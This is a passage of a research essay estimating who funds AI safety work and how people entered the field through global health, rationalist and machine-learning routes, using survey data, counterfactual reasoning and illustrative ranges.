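Some money also flows from AI investments to global health charity. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that it and Good Ventures normally keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is meant to keep its AI policy funding independent of any company that a policy might affect. According to a page by the malaria charity that Manifund cites, Coefficient Giving expects to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars this way by the end of 2027, but the shares could end up worth much more or less.

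AI companies are becoming the largest potential source of funding. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by 1 November. Manifund expects it to give about $250 million for the year. Some of that may fall outside AI safety, because the programme also covers defences against biological and cyber attacks and AI's effects on young people. When investors valued OpenAI at $850 billion, the foundation's stake was worth about $220 billion, or about a thousand times the expected grants.

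Anthropic's seven founders could give even more. The 80% of their shares that they have promised to give away was worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. If a tenth of that went to AI safety over ten years, that would be $378 million a year, almost as much as Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. But the promise isn't legally binding, and the founders first need a way to sell their shares. In November 2026 Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Other employees have also pledged shares.

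It is still unclear who will allocate this money. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide evaluate AI safety grants seriously, and many of them work at Coefficient Giving or Longview. If the new donors rely on them, effective altruist institutions will keep much of their influence over funding even as the share of money from Facebook falls. Some people in the field fear that Anthropic donors will favour technical research over campaigns to slow AI down, because they made their fortunes by building it.

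### Adding companies and governments

Philanthropy pays for only part of AI safety work. The British government announced £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In the United States, the National Science Foundation ran a $20 million safety programme over 2023 and 2024, though Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the money. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay for their own safety teams from investment and sales.

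No company in this group seems to publish a safety budget that could go directly into the table. McAleese guessed that the three companies had 85 technical safety staff in total in 2025. At $400,000 to $600,000 a person for pay and overheads, they would cost $34 million to $51 million a year. Britain's £100 million, spread over three years, comes to a similar annual amount. The low case below uses $45 million a year for the three companies combined and the same for Britain.

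That figure is certainly too low, because it leaves out computing, which can cost more than salaries, and spending by other companies and governments. McAleese's staff figures may also be too low. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia alone promised computing worth $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The high case therefore uses invented round numbers to show what would happen if company spending were much larger.

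| | Philanthropy only | Low case | High case (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company spending | – | $45 million | $1 billion |
| Government spending | – | $45 million | $200 million |
| Total with philanthropy | $568 million | $658 million | $1.77 billion |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 62% | 23% |
| Other philanthropists' share | 28% | 24% | 9% |
| Companies' and governments' share | – | 14% | 68% |

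Coefficient Giving dominates the field's funding in the low case but supplies less than a quarter of it in the high case. Its actual share depends heavily on what counts as safety work inside a company. Engineers who stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon are trying to prevent severe harm, but they also protect the company's product. Including them would move the estimate closer to the high case and make the machine-learning industry the main source of funds.

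Company money was probably a much smaller part of the total in 2016, when few companies had safety teams. The philanthropic shares are therefore more useful for understanding the years when the field was forming, although donors gave in different proportions then.

### Whether Good Ventures needed GiveWell to reach AI

Tuna's history is the best evidence that it did. She was running the couple's giving, and The Washington Post quotes her saying she wasn't very familiar with the technology world when she met Moskovitz. She came to GiveWell through a book about global poverty and stayed because of its openness and willingness to compare causes. She had worked with Karnofsky for about four years by the time he recommended grants on a subject most people thought strange.

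Moskovitz's own account of those years is consistent with this. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded in October 2025, he said he had been investing in AI since 2012, when he backed a company called Vicarious. He and Tuna were then starting to donate in circles close to the effective altruism community, where AI risk was "a big deal". He dismissed the risk as "sci-fi" because he thought developers would keep a powerful system off the internet and turn it off if something went wrong.

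In 2012 Moskovitz lived in Silicon Valley and had money in an AI company, but he still didn't take the risk seriously. He told Stratechery that even in the period of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, he thought language models couldn't do mathematics and would never scale. By then Open Philanthropy had been funding AI safety for about four years. The early grants seem to have depended more on his trust in the people advising him than on his own view of the technology.

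Open Philanthropy's description of how it worked supports this. It wrote in 2024 that some decisions that its staff would until recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's views. Moskovitz recalled that while he was running Asana, he disagreed with Open Philanthropy's programme officers but did not have time to pursue the argument.

The case that the couple would have funded AI safety without GiveWell relies on comparing them with other technology donors. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk all made fortunes in technology and gave money to work on AI risk by 2015 without going through GiveWell. Moskovitz moved in similar circles and had a financial reason to follow AI. He also says that watching the technology changed his mind. He wrote down predictions, later found that they were wrong, and concluded over about five years that he had to focus on AI. He would have seen ChatGPT and its successors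 even if he had never heard of GiveWell.

But many technology billionaires saw the same things and gave little. Jed McCaleb, who made his money in cryptocurrency, has a foundation that once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund reports that this seems not to have happened and that the foundation's website no longer mentions the plan. Schmidt, who ran Google, gave about $10 million to AI safety in 2025, a fortieth of Coefficient Giving's total. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk came to fund AI safety without a charity evaluator, but their examples don't show that people with technology fortunes usually do.

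Moskovitz was recalling events from up to 13 years earlier. His interviewer was openly critical of effective altruism, which gave him a reason to emphasise his independence from it. That makes his admission that he had dismissed the risk more credible. The admission also fits the grant dates better than an account in which he saw the danger early and hired people to act on it.

Judging by these statements, GiveWell's reputation was probably necessary for Good Ventures' AI money from 2015 until about 2020. The case is much weaker for the money that came later, when Moskovitz had reached his own view and AI was in the news every day. That later money is also the larger share. In 2025 alone, Coefficient Giving gave AI safety between $324 million and $409 million, depending on which of its funds we count, compared with about $336 million in all the years up to about 2024. GiveWell's clearest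 contribution was to bring this fortune into the field early, when a $1 million grant was unusual and few other funders were interested.

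## Separating people a route recruited from people already inclined

Just as we can ask whether Tuna and Moskovitz would have funded AI safety without GiveWell, we can ask of each person in the field whether they would have entered it without the route they took. Statisticians approach such questions by defining two potential outcomes for each person, one if the person encounters the route and one if they don't. Only one of the two happens, so nobody can observe both.

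### Four kinds of people

With GiveWell as the route and a career in AI safety as the result, everyone falls into one of four groups:

| | Would enter AI safety without GiveWell | Would not enter without GiveWell |
|---|---|---|
| Enters after reading GiveWell | Already inclined | Recruited |
| Does not enter after reading GiveWell | Diverted | Unaffected |

A route can also lead people away from AI safety, and they are easy to forget. A student who would have gone into the field might read GiveWell, take a job at a malaria charity and stay there.

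Suppose 30 people who read GiveWell now work in AI safety. GiveWell might have recruited all of them or none, and a survey of people in the field can't show which, because recruits and people who were already inclined would both truthfully report that they had read GiveWell. The survey would also miss anyone GiveWell had diverted away from AI safety. If GiveWell had recruited 20 of the 30 and diverted 5 other people, it would have added a net 15 people to the field.

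Who belongs in each group also depends on what "without GiveWell" means. It could mean that one person never came across GiveWell's website but everything else stayed the same. That person might still have joined a student group started by other GiveWell readers. It could also mean that GiveWell never existed. Then the student group and much of Coefficient Giving's money might not have existed either, and a researcher who had never heard of GiveWell might have had no job to apply for. Surveys and experiments can at best address the first version. The second is a historical question that depends partly on whether someone else would have founded a similar charity evaluator.

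Whether someone counts as recruited also depends on when the census is taken. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, credits a career grant and a fellowship with an early start, but would probably have found a way into the field eventually. If that had taken two years without their help, Hazell would count as recruited in a census after one year but as already inclined in one after three.

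### Adding a comparison group

The first step is to ask people outside the field the same questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 safety workers had read GiveWell before they entered AI safety. If 30 of 100 similar outsiders had read it too, having read GiveWell would not help predict who enters the field.

If only 10 of the outsiders had read GiveWell, reading it would be associated with working in safety. The odds of having read it would be 30 to 70, or 0.43, for a safety worker and 10 to 90, or 0.11, for an outsider. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.9, where 1 would mean no association.

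A shared prior inclination could still account for all of it. In the next table, half of the people with a strong wish to do good effectively have read GiveWell, nobody else has, and GiveWell has no effect on anyone's career:

| | Safety workers | Similar outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| People with the inclination | 60 | 20 |
| Of these, read GiveWell | 30 | 10 |
| People without the inclination | 40 | 80 |
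| Of these, read GiveWell | 0 | 0 |
| All who read GiveWell | 30 | 10 |

The totals are the same as before, so the odds ratio is still 3.9. But half of the inclined people in each column have read GiveWell, so among them, reading it doesn't predict working in safety. The overall association appears only because safety workers are three times as likely to be inclined.

The odds ratio also depends on which outsiders are used for comparison. In early 2025 Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults and estimated that 6% would claim to have heard of GiveWell. Comparing the 30 safety workers with that figure would raise the odds ratio to 6.7. The true share is probably lower than 6%, because 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term Rethink Priorities had made up. But the general public is a poor comparison group for a field full of young graduates. Rethink Priorities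 found that people who had attended elite universities were more likely than other university attendees to know about effective altruism. Classmates with the same degree would be a much better comparison group, but nobody seems to have published such a study.

### Asking people what would have happened

The easiest substitute for a comparison group is to ask people to imagine one. Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey did this by asking respondents what had increased the good they expected to do, compared with similar peers such as siblings or classmates.

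Open Philanthropy asked respondents what set them apart from their peers. The comparison takes account of talent and schooling but deliberately leaves out altruism. Open Philanthropy specified that the peers need not share the respondent's "altruistic inclinations and interests". Someone who had always cared more than their classmates about doing good could therefore list that as a factor, and some people did list things like "inherent altruism". That inclination may also have led them to GiveWell or LessWrong.

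Open Philanthropy also asked about replaceability, meaning whether another event would have had a similar effect if the first had never happened. This comes much closer to testing whether a route recruited someone or they were already inclined, but none of the four measures Open Philanthropy used to rank influences includes the answers. The survey also has no real comparison group, because Open Philanthropy invited only people with promising careers.

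About 600 people took a supplement to the EA Survey between December 2023 and January 2024, though not all of them answered every part. The supplement asked whether they would have become involved in effective altruism if the community had done little about the causes that interested them most at the time. Elsey and Moss report that 57.2% thought it at least probable that they would have joined anyway, while 31.5% thought they probably would not have. About 11% leaned neither way.

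For most respondents, then, no single cause seems to have been essential. In the same survey, most people also said the movement's general ideas had done more to get them involved than its specific causes. But if people who came for global health answered like everyone else, a large minority of them (31.5%) would have stayed away from a movement that ignored global health.

That figure can't be converted directly into a share of recruits to AI safety. The question was about joining effective altruism, and someone who would have stayed out of it might still have reached AI safety through a machine-learning job. The question also covered whichever cause each person had cared about, so the 31.5% includes people who would have stayed away from a movement that ignored AI or animals. Only people who had joined answered, and after years in the community they may find it hard to imagine not having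 joined.

Training programmes ask their alumni similar questions. In a survey that MATS published in 2024, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. The combined figure is hard to interpret because "possibly" covers almost any likelihood. Others said MATS had brought publication forward, 14% by one to six months and 10% by more than six.

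*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an evaluation specialist's audit of 17 programmes, reports that only 46% of MATS alumni answered a survey. Thomas-Walters was more struck that 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have found their own way into alignment research, so MATS's results may partly reflect how well it selects people. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because someone willing to work unpaid can still fail to find a supervisor.

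MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. In each cohort it analysed, 83% to 100% of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and recommends reading the results as an upper bound on its impact. The employment data also look unreliable. In the most recent cohort, 94% of the 18 respondents were at a safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company, so either the categories overlap heavily or some coding is wrong.

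The more useful part of the survey is about how MATS had helped:

| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |

Skills had the most mentions of any single answer, but MATS's commentary says connections and CVs dominated the list. That is true if CVs, connections and references are counted together, with 75 mentions, although one person could give several answers. Whether participants gained skills or a better CV matters because a better CV may help one applicant get a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have had. In that case, MATS has changed who works in the field without making it larger. Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published evidence on this.

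In reply to the audit, Ryan Kidd said that MATS mainly exists to get talented people into AI safety faster, and doesn't claim that every one of them would otherwise have gone elsewhere. He pointed to Marius Hobbhahn's statement that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. He also quoted Jesse Hoogland as saying that his research agenda at Timaeus would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later. Founders can judge this better than most people because they know what else they were considering at the time, but they also have good reason to be generous to a programme that helped them.

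### Measuring inclination separately

A personality test could help separate prior inclination from the effect of the routes. In ten studies, psychologists found two moral attitudes that predict whether people like the ideas of effective altruism when they first read about them. Expansive altruism is a willingness to spend one's own time or money on others, even those far away. Effectiveness focus is a willingness to choose whatever does the most good, even if it feels unfair or goes against one's emotions. The correlation between them was only 0.23, so many people have one without the other.

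About 14% of an American online sample averaged at least 5 out of 7 on both scales, compared with 81% of 226 effective altruists. The movement may attract people who score high, or being in it may change how people answer. Other research also has difficulty separating these explanations. *Mapping the Moral Architecture of Effective and Extraordinary Altruism*, a 2025 preprint, studied the values of 119 people who were already effective altruists. *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes a study that found unusual open-mindedness and broad moral concern among people who had already signed the Giving What We Can pledge.

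A survey of 938 students at New York University is more helpful, because most of them had never heard of effective altruism. After reading a one-page introduction, 83 students (8.8%) agreed with the ideas, wanted to learn more and scored highly on both scales. Only 12 of the 83 already knew what effective altruism was.

The other 71 had the right inclination but had not found the movement, so they are the kind of people a route could recruit. But they may also have been less curious or less proactive than the 12 who had already found it, and agreeing with an idea is a much smaller step than changing career. Of all the students, 27% said they would like to sign up for a newsletter, but only 2.3% clicked on the link and at most two subscribed.

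These figures also suggest how much a shared inclination could explain. Among the sympathetic students, 14.5% already knew about effective altruism, compared with about 6.7% of the rest, a ratio of 2.2. In the earlier example, 30% of safety workers and 10% of outsiders had read GiveWell, a ratio of 3. An inclination this strong would produce a ratio of only 2.2 even if every safety worker had it and no outsider did, so it could explain much of the difference in the example, but not all of it.

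That calculation assumes people discover GiveWell the same way they discover effective altruism, and that the test measures the inclination that matters. There is some reason to doubt the second. When a teaching assistant gave the test to 27 first-year students in a Stanford class called Preventing Human Extinction, they scored about the same on average as a group of New York business students. Only one of the 27 scored highly on both scales. The exercise was small and informal, but it suggests that people can be interested in existential risk without having the traits that make effective altruism appealing.

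### Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off

A selective programme's rejected applicants are a better comparison group than people who never applied. If the programme scores applicants and accepts those above a line, the people just above and just below it should be almost equally able and interested. If those just above the line are much more likely to go on to work in AI safety, the programme probably caused the difference. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

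Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group, although they hold the scores and contact details needed to make one. Thomas-Walters proposes checking who works full time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. Researchers could find most of this information on LinkedIn, without needing survey responses. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, responded that it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

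MATS has some of the best data for such a study. Of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, about 600 reached the final stage, about 120 received offers, and 63 went on a waiting list. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Selection is therefore noisy, and the last person accepted may be no better than the first person refused.

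A researcher could compare, within each mentor's ranking, the last applicants to receive offers with the first on the waiting list. This would be better than using the more obvious cut-off, the score that decided who reached the final stage on the largest research track. Mentors almost never ranked applicants who had only just scored high enough, so nearly everyone just above or below that cut-off missed the fellowship.

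The samples are also small. Suppose half the people on the waiting list later work in AI safety anyway, compared with 70% of those who only just got in. A simple comparison would need about 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is more than one MATS cohort can supply. If the true figures were 50% and 60%, the comparison would need nearly 400 in each group. Several programmes would have to pool their data, and some of the people MATS rejected would be fellows in another programme, which would make MATS's effect look smaller.

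Someone who had worked with ML4Good also objected that a study of people near the cut-off would leave out the strongest participants. They expect the best 3 in a group of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the programme. Both could be right, in which case the study would help in deciding whether a programme should admit ten more people but be much less useful in deciding whether it should exist.

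People who apply to MATS already want to work on AI safety, which is the main limitation for the dispute about global health. A cut-off study of MATS applicants would show whether MATS recruits people, but not whether GiveWell had recruited them years earlier. Testing the global health route would require a decision made before people became interested in AI, such as admission to a general effective altruism conference, and several years of follow-up.

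### Experiments and accidents

Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) came fairly close to separating recruitment from prior inclination by studying a conference held in Melbourne in September 2023. In the weeks before the conference, they surveyed people who went on to attend. In the two months after it, they surveyed people on the mailing list who had not attended. They surveyed both groups again about six months after the conference and compared how much each had changed, which removes any fixed difference between the groups. Of 20 numerical measures, only donations showed a significant difference, which Fodor and Tidmarsh attributed mainly to the Australian tax year. Ratings of global poverty, AI risk and other causes barely changed.

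This is mild evidence against the idea that a conference quickly turns supporters of global health into supporters of AI safety. However, only 78 people completed both surveys, and a later calculation put the chance of detecting effects of the size observed at about 23%. Attendees also already had more friends in the movement than non-attendees, 12.9 on average compared with 4.9, and had applied for jobs in it much more recently. Fodor and Tidmarsh could have compared accepted applicants with those the organisers had narrowly rejected, but did not.

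Randomisation avoids such differences at the start. Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work protecting animals, has tried it twice. It invited 68 of 134 applicants to a careers call and 161 of 321 to an online course, choosing them at random and turning down the rest. Six months later, the invited groups had better results than the others on several measures, including career plans, according to its paper *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions*.

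The experiments show that a small organisation can randomise its services, but also that missing survey replies can bias the results. More people in the control groups failed to answer the second survey. If those who had made no progress were especially likely to ignore it, the control groups would look better than they were. If people who had enjoyed the course replied out of gratitude, the course would look better. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, none statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn after 7.5 to 13 months, which avoids relying on replies, but few people change careers that quickly.

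Commenters on Thomas-Walters's audit suggested that MATS could hold a lottery among its strongest applicants. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, that the important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that there may not be many years left to use them. One commenter answered that rankings of good applicants are mostly noise, so a lottery among near-equals would do little harm and might be fairer. Kidd's objections apply less to a study of past applicants, which would not affect who gets a place.

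First contact would be much harder to test this way. A researcher could send a book about effective charities to a random half of new students and wait ten years. If one student in a thousand would have entered AI safety anyway, and the book doubled that rate, the experiment would need about 23,500 students in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A smaller trial could measure whether students joined a group or changed their course of study, but the researcher would then have to assume that these steps lead to careers in AI safety.

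An accident can sometimes substitute for deliberate randomisation. In 2012 a hurricane forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (de Leon and McQuillin, 2016) used the cancellation to estimate that presenting a paper at the conference led to 15 to 17 extra downloads within two years. The pandemic similarly stopped the Australian effective altruism conferences in 2020 and 2021, but it disrupted so much else in students' lives that a comparison with other years would be hard to interpret.

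University groups offer another way to test this, because students founded them in different years. A researcher could check whether more of a university's graduates entered AI safety after a group opened there, using universities without a group at the time to account for the field's general growth. Nobody seems to have done this. The main difficulty is that students have to found the groups, so groups tend to open where students are already interested. The study would also have to separate early groups, which talked a good deal about poverty, from later ones where students could go straight to AI. Otherwise it would measure the effect of student groups in general.

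The remaining option is to record people's plans before a route can change them. The organisers of a 2022 AI safety course looked up all 342 participants about two years later and found that 123 were working roughly full time on AI safety, up from 18 at the start. Of the 105 newcomers, 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career on their application forms, and the organisers believe that most of these would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 had already hoped to enter the field, and the course seems mainly to have helped them do so sooner or better.

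By this count, only about a fifth of the apparent recruits were probably recruits in the strict sense. The figure still depends on the organisers' judgment. Some of the 20 might have become interested anyway as AI improved, and some of the 85 might otherwise have given up. But it relies on what people wrote at the time, which is more dependable than memory. Effective altruism groups could do the same for the global health route by asking newcomers in their first week what they think about AI and looking them up five years later.

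### Crediting routes that work together

Even perfect knowledge of what would have happened to each person would not give shares that add up to 100%. Suppose that 100 people who have read both GiveWell and LessWrong now work in AI safety, and that none of them would have got there without at least one of the two:

| What they needed | People | Lost without GiveWell | Lost without LessWrong | GiveWell's share of credit | LessWrong's share of credit |
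|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Either one | 30 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| GiveWell only | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| LessWrong only | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 50 | 55 | 45 |

By the definition of recruitment used so far, GiveWell recruited 60 of the 100 people and LessWrong recruited 50. The total is 110 because the 40 people who needed both count twice. A typical member of that group might have joined a student society because of GiveWell, heard about AI there, and been persuaded by an essay on LessWrong. Without both GiveWell and LessWrong, that person would not have entered the field.

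The 30 people for whom either route would have been enough create the opposite error. Neither route gets credit for them, because the other would have brought them in, yet all 30 would be missing if both had closed. Some of the people in the 2020 survey who had discovered two groups of ideas separately may belong to this group.

The last two columns divide each person between the routes using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. For each order in which the person could have encountered the routes, the credit goes to the route that made the difference, and the results are then averaged. That is the second route if the person needed both and the first if either was enough, so with two routes both cases average to an even split. Open Philanthropy used a simpler method in 2020. When respondents named career coaching from 80,000 Hours, it gave half the credit to the organisation and half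 to the adviser, and it split credit for jointly run workshops evenly between the two organisations. But it divided credit only within a single answer, so if someone needed four influences in turn and listed all four, each received a full mention.

A donor deciding whether to keep funding GiveWell's outreach would use 60, the number of people the field would lose if GiveWell stopped and LessWrong carried on. A historian dividing the 100 careers among their origins would use 55 and 45, because those shares add up to 100.

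## Combining the evidence into a range for each route

Nobody has surveyed a random sample of the whole field, so an estimate for any route has to combine what the surveys found with a guess about the people they missed. Let w be the share of the field that resembles the people surveyed, g the share of those people who passed through global health, and h the share of everyone else who did. Then:

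share who passed through = wg + (1 − w)h

Suppose w is 0.6, g is 0.3 and h is 0.05. People like the survey respondents who passed through global health make up 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, of the field. Everyone else who passed through it makes up 0.4 × 0.05, or 2%, for a total of 20%. The share recruited is this total multiplied by r, the fraction of those people who would not have come without the route. If half would have come anyway, r is 0.5 and global health recruited 10% of the field.

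For every route, the estimates below count a person as having "passed through" it if it was either their first contact with AI safety or a decisive influence. This test is loose, but it excludes people whose only link to a route is an institution that grew out of it. Otherwise, almost anyone with a Coefficient Giving grant would count under global health.

### Global health in 2026

The best evidence for w comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which lists organisations where about 1,100 people work. Governments, universities and large AI companies employ about 425 of them. The rest, just over 60%, work at independent organisations such as METR and MATS, which Open Philanthropy and its advisers were likely to know well. If the people at independent organisations resemble the respondents and the others don't, w is about 0.6.

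This sorting is crude. Some of Anthropic's staff have long histories in effective altruism, while the 30 people at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute count as independent and may have no tie to it. The list also misses people. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. A plane with 300 seats would hold nearly three times the 110 people listed at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Using 300 instead of 110 would lower w to about 0.52. If the field is really twice as large as the list, and none of the missing people resemble the respondents, w falls to about 0.3. A range of 0.3 to 0.7 for w seems reasonable.

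For g, the 2023 survey suggests a low value, about 0.05, since 4% of respondents named Singer's writing among their four main influences. The 2019 EA Survey suggests a much higher value, since roughly 31% of the people who put the long-term future first seem to have favoured global poverty when they joined. But these people may not be much like AI safety workers. In 2020, 44% of Open Philanthropy's respondents had been undergraduates at one of the world's top 15 universities, compared with about 15% in the 2019 EA Survey.

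The 31% figure also covers only people who joined by 2019, and much of the 2026 workforce arrived later. Suppose 30% of those in the field by about 2023 had passed through global health, but only 10% of later arrivals had. Both numbers are guesses, though the drop fits Bergal's impression in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly.

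The answer then depends on how many people had already arrived. In an estimate shared on LessWrong, 80,000 Hours put the number working directly on existential risk from AI at about 400 in 2023, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. It estimated another 800 in complementary roles, with even less confidence. If the 2026 workforce is 1,400 and nobody has left, 400 earlier arrivals would make g about 16%, 200 would make it 13%, and 1,000 would make it 24%. The high case therefore uses 25%.

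There is almost no evidence about the value of h. About 6% of American adults would claim to have heard of GiveWell, but far fewer have had their careers shaped by it. Researchers outside the older communities are better educated than most adults and perhaps more likely to know of it. The range of 0.01 to 0.05 is a guess that allows for both considerations.

The evidence for r is indirect. Of the 105 people who moved into AI safety after taking a 2022 course, 20 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied, which suggests a value near 0.2. In the EA Survey's 2023 supplement, almost a third of respondents thought they would probably not have joined a movement that did little about their preferred cause. Neither figure measures GiveWell's effect on AI safety. The range used here is 0.2 to 0.5.

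With every input at its low value, 2% of the field passed through global health and 0.4% were recruited by it, which is about a dozen recruits in a field of 2,800 (the size that goes with the low value of w). With every input at its high value, 19% passed through and about 10% were recruited, or about 130 people in a field of 1,400. These limits are not a statistical confidence interval, and the truth is probably well inside them, because all four inputs are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges.

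### The other routes, and the field in 2015

The rationalist route has somewhat better evidence for 2026. At least 11% of the 2023 respondents named a clearly rationalist influence, and two of Bergal's nine hand-picked accounts begin with Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story and LessWrong. The high value for g, 0.35, is a guess that allows for people who started on this route but later named other influences.

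The machine-learning route covers only people with no earlier tie to effective altruism or the rationalists. Most of them will be in the part of the field the surveys missed, so h matters much more than g. Of the 425 people at governments, universities and large companies, about 63% do technical work. The others mostly work on policy and are unlikely to have come from AI research. That suggests an h of around 0.6, with a range of 0.4 to 0.8. A larger w means fewer such people, so the low case for this route uses the high value of w.

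No survey covers the right people for 2015. Open Philanthropy's survey looked for people who had come to its advisers' notice since mid-2017. One person who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then researching existential risk from AI. McAleese's technical groups from that period have 26 staff, 20 of them at MIRI and Bostrom's institute. This total excludes DeepMind, whose listed team is far larger than it would have been in 2015. The other staff numbers are not true 2015 figures either, but they suggest that the older communities made up most of the field, so w was probably between 0.7 and 0.95.

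The 2015 value of g for global health has to come mainly from careers and dates. MIRI is seven years older than GiveWell, and none of the five research leaders with a usable record of first contact began in global health, so a high value of 0.25 is generous.

People who came through a route by 2015 were also less likely to have reached the field by then without it, because there were few jobs, no AI safety courses and no ChatGPT to make them worry about AI. The 2015 values of r for global health and the rationalists are therefore higher than the 2026 values. For example, someone who entered through GiveWell in 2013, but would otherwise have entered after ChatGPT appeared, counts as recruited in the 2015 estimate and as already inclined in the 2026 estimate.

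In each range below, the first value belongs to the low case and the second to the high case:

| Route and year | w | g | h | r | Passed through | Recruited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health, 2015 | 0.7–0.95 | 0.05–0.25 | 0–0.05 | 0.3–0.7 | 4–24% | 1–17% |
| Rationalist, 2015 | 0.7–0.95 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.05–0.2 | 0.3–0.7 | 30–77% | 9–54% |
| Machine learning, 2015 | 0.95–0.7 | 0–0.05 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.4–0.8 | 3–28% | 1–22% |
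| Global health, 2026 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.05–0.25 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.2–0.5 | 2–19% | 0.4–10% |
| Rationalist, 2026 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.11–0.35 | 0.02–0.1 | 0.2–0.5 | 5–28% | 1–14% |
| Machine learning, 2026 | 0.7–0.3 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.4–0.8 | 16–61% | 6–48% |

The values of r for machine learning are guesses, set fairly high because the people counted under this route, by definition, had no earlier tie to the communities that might otherwise have brought them in. Tech wealth has no row because the formula counts the ways people came to the subject, and the donors mostly paid for jobs. They gave at least 80% of philanthropic money in 2025, but that figure can't be used as a share of people.

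The clearest change is in the rationalist route, whose share was at least 30% in 2015 and at most 28% in 2026, so the two ranges don't overlap. Machine learning's share probably rose, though its ranges do overlap. Global health's ranges are too similar to show whether its share rose or fell. Its 2015 range of 4 to 24% amounts to between one and seven people, because the field had only 30.

The share of AI safety researchers who came from global health probably peaked between the two years in the table. Half of Open Philanthropy's 2020 respondents had encountered effective altruism or related ideas by about 2015, and Rose estimates that they took another two to four years to become involved enough for its advisers to recommend them. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's methods added that only 20% of employees at effective altruist organisations in the EA Survey sample had joined the movement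 after 2017. People who joined because of global poverty in the early 2010s would therefore have entered AI safety mostly between 2015 and 2020, after the first estimate but early enough that later arrivals could outnumber them by the second. The opening example, in which 20% passed through global health, may describe the field of about 2020 better than either year in the table.

The high cases for global health and the rationalists in 2015 add up to 101%, before counting anyone from machine learning, because the loose test counts a person once for each route they took. Someone who found GiveWell first and was later persuaded by Yudkowsky counts toward both. If 40% of a field passed through global health, 70% passed through the rationalists and 20% passed through both, the two shares add up to 110% but cover only 90% of the people.

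### Which input matters most

To see how much each guess matters, start from the middle of the global health ranges for 2026. With w at 0.5, g at 0.15, h at 0.03 and r at 0.35, 9% of the field passed through global health and about 3% were recruited. The table changes one input at a time:

| Input changed | Range | Passed through | Recruited |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.05–0.25 | 4–14% | 1.4–4.9% |
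| r | 0.2–0.5 | 9% | 1.8–4.5% |
| w | 0.3–0.7 | 7–11% | 2.3–4.0% |
| h | 0.01–0.05 | 8–10% | 2.8–3.5% |

The most important unknown is what share of people like the survey respondents passed through global health, followed by r, the fraction who would not have come to AI safety otherwise. Learning more about r could more than double the estimate of how many people were recruited, but it would not help determine how many passed through.

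A researcher could narrow the range for g without a new survey. Respondents who answered "university group" may have heard about malaria or AI there. Rose found in *Introduction & Takeaways* that groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40 to 55% of all the impact that the 2020 respondents attributed to effective altruism groups. Old reading lists and event programmes from those four universities would show what many of these people heard when they joined.

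The ranking depends on how the field is defined. Raising g by one percentage point adds w points to the answer, and raising h by one point adds 1 − w. If the field includes everyone who works on robustness and fairness, w might be 0.1. A point on h, the input nobody has measured, then matters nine times as much as a point on g.

For machine learning, w and h matter most even under the narrower definition. With each input at the middle of its 2026 range, an estimated 35% of the field passed through this route. Moving either w or h across its range changes the estimate from 25% to 45%, while moving g across its range changes it only from about 33% to 38%. A survey of safety staff at universities, governments and companies would therefore improve the machine-learning estimate more than another survey of people Coefficient Giving already knows.

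### Common errors

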